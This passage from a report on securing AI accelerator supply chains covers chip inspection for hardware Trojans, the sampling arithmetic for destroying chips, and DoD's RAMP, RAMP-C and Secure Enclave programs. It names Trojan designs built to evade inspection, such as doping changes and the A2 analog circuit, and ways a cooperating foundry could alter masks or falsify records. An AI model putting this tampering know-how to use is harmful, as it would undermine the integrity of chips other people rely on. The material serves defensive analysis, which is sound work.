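- The team found 37 of the 40 changes, or 92.5 percent.
- It found every change at 90, 65 and 40 nm.
- All three changes that it missed were on the 28 nm chip.
- The software wrongly flagged 500 cells out of more than 1.5 million, or about one in 3,000.

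A person can recheck 500 cells by eye, so the false alarms would not be a serious burden at this size. Forty changes are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, and a true rate anywhere from about 80 to 98 percent would fit the result. The rate at 28 nm was also lower than the overall rate. With the changes spread evenly over the four chips, the team would have found seven of ten on the 28 nm chip.

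Some of the difficulty came from the laboratory, not the method. On the 28 nm chip, one speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells. The researchers expect that a clean room, a microscope made for photographing chips and better software would help, and they published all their images and layouts so that others could try. They photographed only the lowest layers, so their search would have missed tampering confined to the wiring higher up.

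The same approach would take much longer on an accelerator. If each image covers a square 10 micrometers on a side, one layer of an 800-square-millimeter processor needs 8 million images. At one image a second, a single microscope would take about 93 days per layer, and nearly four years for a chip with 15 layers. A laboratory could shorten this by using several microscopes, or microscopes with many beams. There would also be more false alarms. At a rate of one per 3,000 standard cells, a processor with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000.

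### X-rays and newer chips

X-rays can pass through all the layers at once, so no polishing is needed. In X-ray tomography, a computer combines views from many angles into a three-dimensional picture, as a hospital scanner does. TRUST funded early work on this by the Information Sciences Institute, Stanford, Argonne National Laboratory and Xradia, a maker of X-ray microscopes.

The resolution has since become fine enough to follow the wires in advanced processors. In 2017 a group at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland imaged part of an Intel processor made at 22 nm and resolved details of about 15 nm. In 2024 the institute reached a resolution of about 4 nm on a piece of a commercial chip from the 7 nm generation.

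These experiments used a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building, and the samples were only micrometers across. Inspectors have to cut each sample out of the chip, so at this resolution the method destroys the chip, as stripping does. An 800-square-millimeter die also contains millions of areas of that size. The X-ray results show that an inspector could examine a suspicious spot on a modern chip in detail, but nobody has publicly searched a whole accelerator chip this way.

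### Trojans that researchers have built

Each inspection method misses different kinds of tampering, so an attacker would choose a Trojan that the inspection in use is likely to miss. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) cites two well-known demonstrations that exploit different weaknesses.

In 2013 researchers described a Trojan that changes only the doping, the atoms that a foundry implants in the silicon. They showed that it could weaken a random number generator enough for an attacker to guess encryption keys made from its output, while the generator still passed its standard tests. The transistors and wires keep their shapes, so comparing ordinary images with the layout would not reveal the change. Inspectors can also examine the doping, but revealing the doped regions takes extra work on every chip. Wilt and colleagues listed these regions among the features a full comparison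 might have to cover.

In 2016 a team at the University of Michigan built A2, a malicious analog circuit about the size of a single logic gate, into a working processor. The circuit gives an attacker control of the processor after a pattern of activity that normal software is very unlikely to produce. Functional tests would almost certainly not produce this pattern either, and one gate among many thousands has hardly any effect on total power or timing. An image comparison could find the circuit because it is visible in the silicon, but the software would have to detect one small structure and not classify it as harmless filler.

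Pagliarini, who cowrote the survey of split manufacturing, helped show in real silicon that an attacker can insert a Trojan into a finished layout. Inspectors therefore can't assume that a foundry given a clean design lacks the time or space to tamper with it.

Designers can make such additions easier to detect. *T-TER* (2019) proposes surrounding the most sensitive wires in the layout with extra wires that anyone attaching a Trojan would have to disturb. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Defensive Wire Routing* describes a similar technology that allows every chip to be checked after manufacture without destroying it, an advantage over inspection by microscope. The approach protects only the wires the designer chooses, so it suits a processor with a few critical signals better than an accelerator, where model weights pass through much of the chip.

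### Has a foundry ever done this?

Nobody has publicly confirmed that any foundry has put a Trojan into a customer's chip. *The hacker in your hardware*, an older magazine article, reports that no large-scale hardware attack of any kind had been confirmed by then, but describes such attacks as inevitable. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on Supermicro server boards. That story concerned board assembly rather than a foundry, and Supermicro, Apple and Amazon all denied it.

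The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that foundries are honest. Few laboratories can search a modern chip, and an intelligence agency that found a Trojan might keep it secret. But a foundry caught altering chips could lose most of its customers, so its owners have a strong reason to prevent it. Wilt and colleagues conclude from this that an attacker may leave many designs alone because the risk of exposure is too high, so a record of clean chips doesn't show that the next design will be clean.

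### How many chips to destroy

Inspectors can strip only a sample, because they can't use a chip after photographing its layers. If a fraction *p* of the chips is altered and the inspectors pick *n* chips at random from a large supply, the chance that at least one altered chip is in the sample is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The term in parentheses is the chance that one chip is clean, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* chips are clean.

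| Chips destroyed | Every chip altered | One in 100 altered | One in 10,000 altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 100% | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | more than 99.99% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 100% | almost 100% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 100% | almost 100% | 95% |

Finding a change made to every chip therefore takes only one sample, provided the inspection can detect it. If only one chip in 10,000 were altered, an AI developer with 100,000 accelerators would have about ten altered ones. The developer would have to destroy about 26,000 chips for a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of the ten. That is slightly fewer than the table gives, because the developer's supply is limited. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the destroyed chips would cost about $780 million, before any laboratory work.

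The formula also assumes that inspectors recognize every altered chip they strip. If they recognize each one with probability *d*, the chance of finding at least one becomes 1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. This version works when misses are random, such as those caused by dust on an image, because another copy gives inspectors another chance to spot the change. More copies don't help if the method can't detect the change. For example, if the microscope doesn't show doping, inspectors will miss a doping Trojan however many chips they strip.

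Altering only a few chips is harder for a foundry than it appears from the arithmetic, because the same masks print every wafer. A very large processor also takes up most of a mask's area, so a change to the mask normally reaches every die. To alter only a few, an attacker would need a second mask and a way to use it on selected wafers without other staff noticing. It would be easier to swap dies during packaging, or to build the same dormant Trojan into every chip and activate only some of them. With a dormant Trojan, one sample would again be enough, because every chip would contain it.

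If the attacker changes whole wafers, inspectors can do much better than random sampling by taking one chip from each wafer. A wafer holds about 64 of the largest dies, so 100,000 accelerators need roughly 1,560 wafers, and the developer would lose 1.6 percent of its chips. The laboratory work would be the larger problem. Even if each laboratory could finish one chip a week, far faster than the earlier estimate for a single microscope, 30 laboratories would need a year.

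TRUST's planners had hoped to avoid this by stripping a single chip and checking the rest without damage. Collins listed determining whether all the chips on a wafer are identical as one of the program's main technical challenges. Side-channel measurements might be enough for a small chip, but they would miss most small changes in a processor with 50 billion transistors. A foundry's machines already record data on every wafer as they make it, and DoD's later programs tried to use those records as evidence.

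## RAMP and the shift from cleared people to factory data

DoD planned to judge chips by factory records and similar data from the design stage, an approach it called quantifiable assurance. Factories already kept such records to find and fix faults. If the evidence was good enough, DoD could use commercial foundries whose workers had no security clearances. The method came out of an earlier effort to obtain a chip for military GPS receivers, and DoD's main trial of it was Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes (RAMP), which began in 2020.

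### The military GPS chip

An enemy can easily jam GPS signals or broadcast false ones, so the military uses M-code, a more powerful, encrypted GPS signal. The Air Force wanted a small, low-power M-code receiver card built around a new custom chip. *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) explains how the program got permission to use a commercial foundry. Victoria Coleman was the Air Force's chief scientist at the time.

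The program's studies found no workable alternative design, and no foundry that was accredited or complied with US arms-export rules had technology good enough for the chip. Instruction 5200.44 required an accredited supplier, so the program requested an exception from the Pentagon's acquisition office, which refused. The program then wrote an analysis to show that specific protective measures could make a commercial foundry secure enough. It consulted the Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC), DARPA and Sandia National Laboratories, among others. The under secretary in charge of acquisition approved this version and cited it as a pilot for the rest of DoD.

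The export rules were a separate obstacle because they restrict who may see the design of a defense item. The program argued that its chip would not be a defense item when it left the foundry, since the military features would be loaded only after manufacture. The government clarified the rules in 2019, and the State Department ruled that they did not cover the chips as manufactured. DoD invited bids that December.

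Getting both approvals took more than two years. The chip is probably the jam-resistant GPS chip that the National Academies cited as an example of regulatory delay. Coleman's account suggests that both the accreditation rule and the export rules contributed to the delay.

The program kept its secrets from the foundry by leaving them out of the chip. AI developers similarly load model weights onto accelerators long after manufacture. But a dishonest foundry could still add a circuit that captures data loaded later, so the method also requires evidence that the foundry hasn't tampered with the chip.

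That evidence was incomplete in 2023, when the GPS chip was still in design and verification. DoD had required the contractors to share all their design information with JFAC, but the owners of some licensed circuit blocks had not agreed, so the files arrived with important blocks missing. As a result, reviewers could not fully rebuild the design and check it independently. Coleman nevertheless concludes that the program demonstrated commercial foundries' ability to meet DoD's requirements. That claims too much, because the program had shown that DoD could be persuaded to approve a commercial foundry, but not yet that the resulting chips would be sound.

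### RAMP's teams and chips

DoD gave notice of RAMP in March 2020 and chose the first companies that September, according to NSTXL's *Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes using Advanced Commercial Capabilities (RAMP)* (2020). C4ISRNET's *Pentagon inks $197 million in contracts for microelectronics* (2020) reported that Microsoft and IBM shared $24.5 million. In its announcement, DoD said the earlier security model had "severely limited our ability to work with leading-edge firms." In December it added Qualcomm, which agreed to report on how it protects its own commercial chips.

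RAMP concentrated on back-end design, which turns a circuit description into the exact shapes the foundry will make. The Department of Defense's *Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes using Advanced Commercial Capabilities (RAMP) Project Phase 1* (2021) explains that this stage is hard because its methods depend closely on one foundry's process. A separate program, RAMP-C, dealt with access to a new manufacturing process at Intel.

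IBM's team promised DoD access to several advanced foundries in the United States and a service that would eventually pay for itself, according to Semiconductor Digest. Microsoft's team planned a shared design environment in the company's government cloud. In August 2021 DoD chose Microsoft for the second phase, in which defense contractors would use this environment to design real chips.

Engineers at BAE Systems and Raytheon ran commercial design software in the cloud and sent the finished layouts to the foundries from there. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that nobody had designed and delivered such chips this way before, and quoted a BAE manager who said simulations ran three times faster. A shared environment gives defenders fewer networks to watch, but someone who broke into it might reach several companies' designs at once. The system had approval for sensitive unclassified data, so a contractor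 could not have used it for a classified layout.

The teams completed three designs:

- a BAE microprocessor for use in space;
- a BAE chip called N-Path, which combines analog and digital circuits;
- a Raytheon digital transceiver in the form of a chiplet, a small die that shares a package with others.

Intel made two of the three chips on its Intel 16 process, and GlobalFoundries made the third on its 12 nm process. Design began in November 2021, the layouts went to the foundries in December 2022, and the wafers were finished in May 2023. Microsoft called the chips state-of-the-art, though both processes were well behind the leading edge. DMEA accredited GlobalFoundries' 12 nm process in spring 2023, so DoD could have had the GlobalFoundries chip made under the old rules only months later.

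### Following one wafer lot

According to Coleman, DoD wants to use factory data to check whether the wafers stopped somewhere without a good reason, whether the foundry made more chips than the customer ordered, and whether it treated this customer's wafers differently from others.

Suppose the GPS chip reaches a commercial foundry, which starts a lot of 25 wafers. If the lot goes through 500 steps in eight weeks, each step takes about 2.7 hours on average, including the wait before it. The factory's computers log when the lot reaches and leaves each machine, which settings the machine uses and which mask it loads. Other machines measure the results, and staff record every wafer they scrap. The table gives examples of what an analyst might find in these records.

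| Record | Suspicious sign | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival and departure times | The lot waits 20 hours before one step | The machine broke down |
| Use of each mask | The factory exposed 27 wafers with a mask meant for 25 | Staff repeated two bad exposures |
| Machine settings | The dose of implanted atoms differs from the approved value | Engineers corrected a drift in the process |
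| Scrapped wafers | Two wafers are missing and nobody recorded their destruction | Someone forgot to fill in the record |

The analyst has to compare several records to tell tampering from an ordinary problem. If the machine's log shows a repair and other lots waited too, the repair probably caused the 20-hour delay. If the other lots went straight through, someone may have diverted this one. The analyst would then check where the masks were during those hours and whether later measurements changed.

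The mask log can reveal overproduction in a similar way. A foundry that starts 25 wafers, scraps 2 and ships 23 has accounted for all of them. If the log contains two further exposures with no record of a repeat, the foundry may have made two extra wafers. If each chip measured 4 mm by 4 mm, those wafers would hold about 8,000 chips, which someone could sell or study.

A changed machine setting usually affects the whole wafer, so the test transistors on it should behave differently too. But normal variation also produces unusual readings. Engineers often flag a measurement when it falls more than three standard deviations from the average, which happens by chance about 0.27 percent of the time. With one measurement per wafer at each of the 500 steps, the lot would produce 12,500 measurements and about 34 false alarms. An order of 100,000 large accelerators would need about 62 such lots and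 produce roughly 2,100 false alarms.

These checks work best against tampering that disturbs the factory's routine. They could easily miss a change to the mask data made before the lot started, because every machine would still run on schedule with the approved settings. To find that change, DoD would have to compare the mask with the original layout or strip a finished chip and photograph it.

This analysis requires several organizations to cooperate. The foundry supplies the manufacturing records, and the contractor supplies the design files and the results of its own checks. The vendors of design software and licensed blocks must let outsiders see their material. The research organization Battelle examined the data as part of RAMP, and MITRE, which runs research centers for the government, made an independent assessment. The DoD office buying the chip must then decide whether it can accept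 the remaining risk.

### What the RAMP pilots found

According to Coleman, the companies already collected everything DoD asked for except the country of origin. Both design teams and both foundries delivered the requested data. This mattered because a commercial foundry is unlikely to install new equipment for a customer as small as DoD.

The pilots also revealed problems in the designs or their records. Coleman mentions inconsistencies, previously undetected vulnerabilities and gaps in the data, but gives no details. A Raytheon executive quoted by Microsoft said the method had uncovered several ways to make the company's design more secure.

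Using the data was harder than collecting it. Companies reported it by hand in different formats, and reviewers had far more data than they could easily analyze. Licenses for some circuit blocks allowed only named individuals to see the material, and some software vendors required a nondisclosure agreement before a reviewer could look at their tools' output. Coleman calls the sharing of proprietary data a major barrier that may be hard to overcome outside a small pilot.

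Timing was another difficulty. If an analyst questions a 20-hour delay while the lot is still in the factory, the foundry can stop and investigate. If the question comes two months later, DoD may have to choose between throwing away finished wafers and using chips it doubts.

RAMP tested only the lowest of JFAC's three levels of assurance and did not cover packaging. When the panel reported in August 2023, a preliminary assessment of the design data was complete, but reviewers were still working through the manufacturing data. Coleman describes no trial in which someone secretly altered a wafer lot to see whether the analysts would notice, which is roughly how DARPA had tested its inspection methods 15 years earlier. Without such a test, the pilots showed that DoD could obtain factory data but not how much tampering analysts could detect with it.

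DoD told the panel that its pilot programs, which included RAMP and a packaging program called SHIP, had the equivalent of about four full-time staff, of which government employees made up less than one. The panel could not work out how much DoD was spending in total on quantifiable assurance.

The second phase of RAMP was due to end that same month. Microsoft had said the program would turn next to secure manufacturing and that other defense and commercial projects could now use the design environment. RAMP's parent program has continued on a much larger scale. DoD requested $512.2 million for it in fiscal year 2026, according to HigherGov's *Trusted & Assured Microelectronics*, though this pays for many projects besides developing quantifiable assurance.

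### Where the Air Force panel saw the risk

Coleman led a panel of 27 experts from government, the defense and chip industries, and universities. For each step in a custom chip's life, they assessed how likely an adversary was to tamper with the chip, given the protections available, and how much harm this would do. They assessed the theft of secrets in a similar way. The table gives their ratings for the manufacturing steps.

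| Step | Likelihood of tampering | Overall tampering risk | Risk to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | High | High | Depends on the program |
| Verification of the design | Medium | Medium-high | Depends on the program |
| Mask making | Low | Medium-low | Low |
| Wafer fabrication | Low | Medium-low | Low |
| Packaging | High | High | Medium-high |
| Testing of finished chips | High | High | Medium-high |
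| Configuration and programming | High | High | Depends on the program |

The panel thought tampering would do serious harm at any step, so the differences in overall risk come entirely from how likely it thought tampering was at each one. It believed an adversary would find it extremely difficult to alter a chip unnoticed in an advanced wafer factory. The factory's checks offer little protection against tampering during design or after the wafers leave.

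The panel therefore concluded that DoD had put most of its effort into protecting masks and wafers, where the panel saw the least risk and DoD had the least influence. DoD had made only minimal efforts at the steps where its own contractors do much of the work and where it could more easily set the rules. The panel advised DoD to put new money into design, packaging, testing and configuration.

The panel based the ranking on expert judgment and did not calculate it from known attacks. Five members worked for companies on Microsoft's RAMP team, including Intel and Microsoft. They knew the industry well, but their employers would benefit if DoD relaxed its rules on commercial foundries. The panel also included experts from the NSA, the Navy and Sandia, and heard a classified briefing on threats. Coleman reports that the members agreed on the findings.

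One finding is that nobody can quantify assurance, which makes "quantifiable assurance" a misleading name. Engineers can use a machine's past failures to estimate how often it will fail, but there is no comparable record of secret attacks on chips. An attacker who knows which checks DoD uses will also try to avoid them. The panel recommended assurance cases instead. An assurance case consists of a claim, such as "nobody altered this chip during testing," and the evidence, reasoning and assumptions behind it. Someone who disagrees can challenge a particular assumption, which is hard to do with a single score.

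The panel also found that DoD was not applying the method to catalog parts, so it would not have covered a GPU bought from Nvidia. Going by the panel's ranking, the weak points of a custom accelerator would be its large package and extensive firmware, and RAMP had not tried the method on packaging.

### If the foundry cooperates with the attacker

The panel's low rating for wafer fabrication makes sense for a lone insider. An employee who wants to alter a wafer lot has to get past access controls and change something on machines that other people watch. The employee also has to hope that nobody investigates the results, and engineers look into unexplained variation because it costs the company money.

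A foundry whose managers cooperate with an intelligence service is much more dangerous. The managers could order staff to change the mask data and describe the change as a correction. The engineers who would normally catch the problem would either know about it or believe the customer had approved it. Every lot of the chip would contain the same change, so comparing lots would not reveal it.

The managers could also edit the records before DoD saw them. DoD says its method is based on "zero trust," an idea from network security. NDIA's *Zero Trust for Hardware Supply Chains* (2021) explains that this means trusting no person or component by default and assuming that an adversary is already in the supply chain. Applied strictly, the principle would also cover the foundry's data, so DoD would need an independent way to check at least some of it, such as measuring test structures on the wafers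 in its own laboratory.

The panel's public findings do not rate a cooperating foundry separately, but they include some checks that would still work. At the panel's highest level of integrity, JFAC would physically examine the finished chips, and one sample could be enough because every chip would contain the change. Designers can also include "canary" structures, small circuits that reveal whether the factory followed the intended process. A foundry that knew about the canaries could leave them alone and alter something else, so inspection protects better.

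Full cooperation seems unlikely at a US foundry with many commercial customers to lose, especially since several people would probably need to keep the secret. It is more plausible in a country whose government can give companies secret orders. The panel wanted DoD to be able to use foundries in allied places such as Taiwan, Japan and Europe, and its ranking is reasonable for those foundries if their managers are honest. An AI developer that fears a leading state can't assume the managers are honest, and should rate wafer fabrication as a higher risk than the panel did.

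### Combining the two methods

The panel thought that DoD had wrongly treated the Trusted Foundry program and quantifiable assurance as rivals. The trusted foundry mainly protects confidentiality by controlling who can see a design. According to Coleman, it assumes that commercial practices produce an unaltered chip but does not verify this. Factory data can help verify that a chip is unaltered, but it can't stop a worker from looking at a classified layout.

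The panel therefore proposed that every program start from good commercial practice and add layers of protection, which it called overlays, as needed. A program that needed more evidence of integrity would add the data checks. If its chip fell under the arms-export rules, it would also limit who could see the design, and for a classified chip it would use cleared people as well.

The panel said that a foundry could add a classified overlay without a separate production line by controlling access to data and having cleared staff oversee the handling of wafers and masks. Cost estimates ranged from $200 million to $5 billion, and the panel found none credible without further analysis. At the low end, several foundries might offer the service if the government paid, while at the high end DoD would probably support only one or two.

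The panel also wanted designers to make chips that depend less on the foundry's honesty. The GPS program had already shown that designers could load secret functions after manufacture. They can also give each chip a permanent identity that makes counterfeits easier to spot, or build in circuits that test the chip while it runs. Inspectors can look for activity in parts of the chip that should be idle.

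The panel proposed a standards board led by the NSA and a single office to help programs find suitable suppliers. It suggested that DoD aim for risk that is "as low as reasonably practicable," a British safety principle that weighs each reduction in risk against its cost. Coleman adds that no known DoD program had made chips to reduce risk regardless of cost. RAND's SL5 may require something close to that, so DoD's past programs offer little relevant experience.

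### The dispute over proof

A disagreement between DoD and a congressional committee led to the panel's creation. In its July 2022 report on the defense authorization bill, the committee said that quantifiable assurance was more viable in the long run than dedicated trusted foundries. It argued that commercial companies already used such methods to make millions of chips a day, so DoD could adopt them at a reasonable cost and without requiring cleared workers.

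DoD had told its Inspector General that the new method must first be proven to give protection "equal to or greater than" the trusted foundry's. The committee worried that this requirement was "an insurmountable hurdle," because nobody can fully prove any security model. It asked the Air Force's chief scientist for an independent review.

DoD's condition was reasonable for classified designs because the new method does not keep uncleared workers from seeing a layout, so DoD would have lost that protection by switching methods. The condition made less sense for integrity. The trusted foundry did not verify that its chips were unaltered, so DoD had no measured level of protection for the new method to match.

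The committee's argument had a different weakness. Commercial success shows that the data exists and is cheap to collect, but it is little evidence that the data would expose a deliberate attack. Factories that make millions of good chips are clearly skilled at finding accidental defects, because these reduce the number of chips they can sell. A well-made Trojan leaves the chip working and may not affect the yield at all.

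Some people in industry shared DoD's caution. In a 2021 paper, NDIA called zero trust for hardware immature, said its costs and effectiveness were unknown, and warned that a poor version could create a false sense of security. It recommended using the new methods alongside accreditation. Two GlobalFoundries employees helped write the paper, and the company had an interest in keeping the trusted foundry, but the RAMP pilots later confirmed several of the practical difficulties.

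The panel accepted that the new method was less mature but called this a bad excuse for doing nothing. It wanted DoD to keep using the trusted foundry to protect secrecy while developing the data checks to ensure integrity.

### Section 224 and the rules since

Section 224 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 had already required DoD to establish standards for trusted supply chains and operational security in microelectronics. By 2024 DoD was three years behind, according to the National Academies, which blamed the pandemic and the difficulty of developing and staffing new processes. In 2023 Coleman found that no standard for microelectronics assurance existed, although industry standards such as those for car electronics could serve as models.

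The National Academies urged DoD to carry out section 224 in full. They also asked it to publish a policy on evidence-based assurance, update Instruction 5200.44 and give the NSA enough resources to analyze threats. They warned against separate technical rules for DoD, because a foundry would have to maintain them alongside the rules its other customers use.

DoD adopted part of this program in its June 2025 instruction, which accepts evidence-based assurance but still prefers accredited suppliers for custom chips. Evidence mostly supplements accreditation rather than replacing it. The term "evidence-based" fits the panel's finding better than "quantifiable" did because it doesn't imply a precise score.

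The NSA's custom-chip guidance of August 2026 covers only the lowest level of assurance, which RAMP's pilots tested while looking for faults in a draft of the standard. Programs with more critical chips have to work out more of the method themselves.

DoD is working with industry and universities to prepare another US foundry to make radiation-hardened chips. According to NCMS's *Optimization of Microelectronics for Improved Maintenance and Sustainment*, the foundry would first learn to handle export-controlled and other sensitive data, and could then work toward full Trusted status.

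## RAMP-C and Intel's Secure Enclave

The three chips from RAMP used processes well behind the leading edge. A companion program, Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes – Commercial (RAMP-C), dealt with Intel 18A, a process that Intel was still developing for its own processors and also hoped to sell to outside customers. DoD had learned from its experience with IBM and GlobalFoundries that its orders could not keep a factory at the leading edge. RAMP-C therefore recruited large commercial chip companies as well as defense contractors. If the commercial companies filled the factory, DoD could place its small orders on a production line that other customers were paying for.

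According to Intel (2026), RAMP-C began in autumn 2021. Intel announced its completion on July 28, 2026. DoD's research and engineering office ran the program under an "other transaction" agreement, a type of contract for prototypes that has fewer rules than ordinary defense procurement.

18A changes both the transistor and the wiring. In the new transistor, called RibbonFET, the gate that switches the current surrounds thin ribbons of silicon on all sides, so less current leaks when the transistor is off. Intel also moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer, the arrangement that would complicate split manufacturing. The company says the two changes improve performance per watt and fit more circuitry into the same area. Both gains are useful in missiles and satellites, where space and power are limited.

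### Test chips on an unfinished process

A foundry normally gives customers a finished process design kit before they start serious work. The models in an early kit estimate how fast a transistor will switch and how much current it will leak, but the foundry may not have made enough wafers to confirm those estimates. The rules on wire widths and spacing can also change, which forces engineers to redo completed layouts, and few companies want to pay for that work.

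DoD paid for prospective customers' test chips under RAMP-C. In February 2024 the head of Intel's foundry business, Stu Pann, said that IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia were running test chips through the program. Tom's Hardware's *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others* quotes him as saying that the money let them "operate with immature PDKs [process design kits], which normally they wouldn't do". In return, Intel learned how prospective customers rated 18A on power, performance, area and cost.

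The companies have not published what was on their test chips. A typical one contains samples of memory, pieces of a processor and many simple measuring circuits. A common measuring circuit is the ring oscillator, a loop with an odd number of inverters, gates that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. The loop can never settle, so it switches back and forth at a frequency of

f = 1 / (2*Nt*)

where *N* is the number of inverters and *t* is the delay of each. With 101 inverters and a delay of 5 picoseconds, the loop runs at about 990 MHz. If the kit predicted 1,100 MHz, the real transistors are about 10 percent slower than the model, and the foundry has to correct either the model or the process.

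### Who took part and what they made

Intel divides RAMP-C into three phases:

- In the first, it developed the process, the design tools and the licensed circuit blocks that customers would need for test chips.
- In the second, it brought in commercial and defense customers and enlarged the set of circuit blocks for 18A.
- In the third, it supported the tape-out and testing of early prototypes of defense products.

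Nvidia, Qualcomm, Microsoft and IBM joined RAMP-C during its first two phases, according to Tom's Hardware, and Boeing and Northrop Grumman followed in July 2023. DoD awarded the third phase in April 2024. ExecutiveBiz's *Intel Foundry Wraps Up RAMP-C, Turns to Secure Enclave for Defense Chips* reports that two more defense customers, Trusted Semiconductor Solutions and Reliable MicroSystems, joined in January 2025.

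This does not mean that the companies had products made on 18A. Engineers use a test chip to measure the manufacturing process, and it may have no other function. A prototype performs the functions of a planned product, but it can come from a few wafers, and the designers may change it after testing. A product has to pass tests of its lifetime and tolerance for heat and cold, and the factory has to make it repeatedly at a predictable cost.

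RAMP-C reached the prototype stage. Intel doesn't say how many prototypes it made, which companies designed them or whether they worked as intended. Intel says the third phase demonstrates readiness for secure manufacturing at scale, but a few prototypes could not demonstrate that. The PC processors that Intel makes for itself on 18A are better evidence of readiness.

The commercial half of the program is harder to judge. DoD paid some of the world's largest chip buyers to try 18A early, and one of them, Microsoft, chose it for a chip. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced the decision at an Intel event in February 2024 but didn't identify the chip. When Intel announced the close of RAMP-C more than two years later, it named no product from any of these companies. The others may have found the process unsuitable, or they may have liked it and waited for better yields. The measurements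 that would show which explanation is right are private.

### Secure Enclave and its funding

RAMP-C was supposed to lead to production, and DoD and Intel set up Secure Enclave for that purpose. Tom's Hardware's *Intel confirms $3 billion award for Secure Enclave* describes it as a program to make advanced chips in the United States for military and intelligence use, with up to $3 billion in direct CHIPS Act funding.

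The earlier plan called for $3.5 billion, of which DoD would pay $2.5 billion and the Commerce Department the rest. DoD withdrew its share in early 2024. Congress then required CHIPS money to cover the program, which left less for Intel's commercial factories. The government finalized both awards in November 2024. The commercial grant was $7.86 billion, down from the proposed $8.5 billion.

DoD's withdrawal moved the cost to a budget meant for the commercial industry, though DoD remained the intended customer. The Secure Enclave award is almost the same size as the 2023 GlobalFoundries contract, but it funds the development of a supplier, while the GlobalFoundries contract caps what the government may order. Weapons programs will presumably still have to pay for their own designs and chips.

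In August 2025 the Trump administration took shares in Intel in exchange for money the company had expected to receive as grants. The government received about 10 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, according to Particle News' *Intel returns to profit as cost cuts and new backers lift Q3*. Intel said that $5.7 billion of this was CHIPS grant money it had been awarded but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave. Intel still had to deliver the Secure Enclave program.

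The government took no seat on Intel's board, but it received a warrant to buy roughly another 5 percent of the company at $20 a share if Intel ever owns less than 51 percent of its foundry business. Intel's shares closed at $57.45 on November 18, 2026, according to ABC Money's *Intel Lands First External Customer for Its 18A Chips* (2026). At that price, a sale of the foundry business would be expensive for Intel's other shareholders. DoD had nothing similar when IBM gave up its chip factories. But the warrant only discourages a sale, and Intel could still keep the factories and stop developing new processes, as GlobalFoundries did in 2018.

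The shareholding also gives the government a conflict of interest. As a customer, it should reject 18A chips if the evidence for their integrity is weak, but it would lose money on its shares if a public rejection drove other customers away.

### What is public about its security

Secure Enclave covers design, fabrication and advanced packaging, and builds on RAMP-C and SHIP, DoD's packaging program with Intel. Neither Intel nor the government has published the number of wafers, the list of chips or the rules for staff. Some of this information is probably classified, since the customers include intelligence agencies.

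It is unclear whether the program has its own clean room, the filtered space where a factory processes wafers. With a separate room, Intel could admit only cleared staff and keep every wafer, mask and machine record inside. According to Tom's Hardware, a dedicated facility would be ideal, but Intel probably chose another approach because of the cost, since military chips bring in only 1 or 2 percent of revenue for a foundry like Intel's. Intel has not confirmed this.

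The size of the award supports the inference. Three billion dollars would pay for only a small part of a leading-edge factory, but it is within the range of estimates Coleman's panel heard for adding classified protections to an existing line. On such a line, the government's wafers would go through the same machines as commercial ones.

Sharing a production line with commercial products has a security advantage. Measurements from thousands of commercial wafers give analysts a baseline, so they have a better chance of noticing if someone treated a government lot differently. The disadvantage is that many more people, including employees of equipment vendors, work near the wafers and maintain the machines.

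It is also unclear whether DMEA has accredited 18A. In its July 2026 statement, Intel repeatedly calls its manufacturing "trusted" but doesn't mention DMEA, and a company can use the word without being accredited. Without accreditation, a program that wanted a custom 18A chip for a covered system would have to justify the choice with other evidence or get a senior official's approval. Accreditation would cover only the services DMEA had assessed, so a fabrication plant could have it while the packaging plant did not.

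### How well 18A works

Intel has used 18A for its own products since late 2025. Manufacturing Dive reports that Intel opened a factory in Chandler, Arizona, specifically for 18A wafers. The first designs to run on the process were Panther Lake, a PC processor, and Clearwater Forest, a server processor, according to Intel (2024).

When Lip-Bu Tan became chief executive in March 2025, the yield, or share of good chips on a wafer, was low and unpredictable. Tan later called it "horrible." In the first months of 2026 he said it was improving by 7 to 8 percent a month, and he repeated the figure in May, according to TrendForce's *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected* (2026). In November he put the yield at about 70 percent. These are Tan's remarks to investors and journalists, and no outside party has published a measurement.

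Tan's figure also needs a chip size, because a large die is more likely than a small one to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, a common estimate of the yield is

*Y* = e^(−*AD*)

where *A* is the area of the die and *D* is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. Suppose the 70 percent refers to a PC die of 100 square millimeters, which is a guess. A processor of 800 square millimeters covers eight times the area, so its yield would be 0.7⁸, or about 6 percent. A wafer with 64 such dies would contain about four without a defect.

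An accelerator company would not have to discard the other 60, because accelerators consist of many identical units and designers include spares so that they can switch off the faulty ones. They can also divide the processor into smaller dies and join the good ones in a package. A die of 200 square millimeters would have a yield of 49 percent on the same assumptions. Even so, a process that is good enough for PCs can still be expensive for accelerators.

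Customers care about yield, the share of chips that pass testing, but also about how much the passing chips differ from each other. Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO recognizes its 18A node for external customers* (2026) reports that Intel admitted in 2026 that 18A still suffered from variability. Two chips from the same wafer might therefore run at noticeably different speeds or use different amounts of power. This makes products harder to plan, and it would also make tampering harder to detect from power or timing.

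Intel's 18A costs have fallen as the process has improved. Hsiao (2026) writes in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* that individual products and the foundry business have benefited at different speeds, and that Intel's programs for outside customers are unfinished.

### Outside customers and revenue

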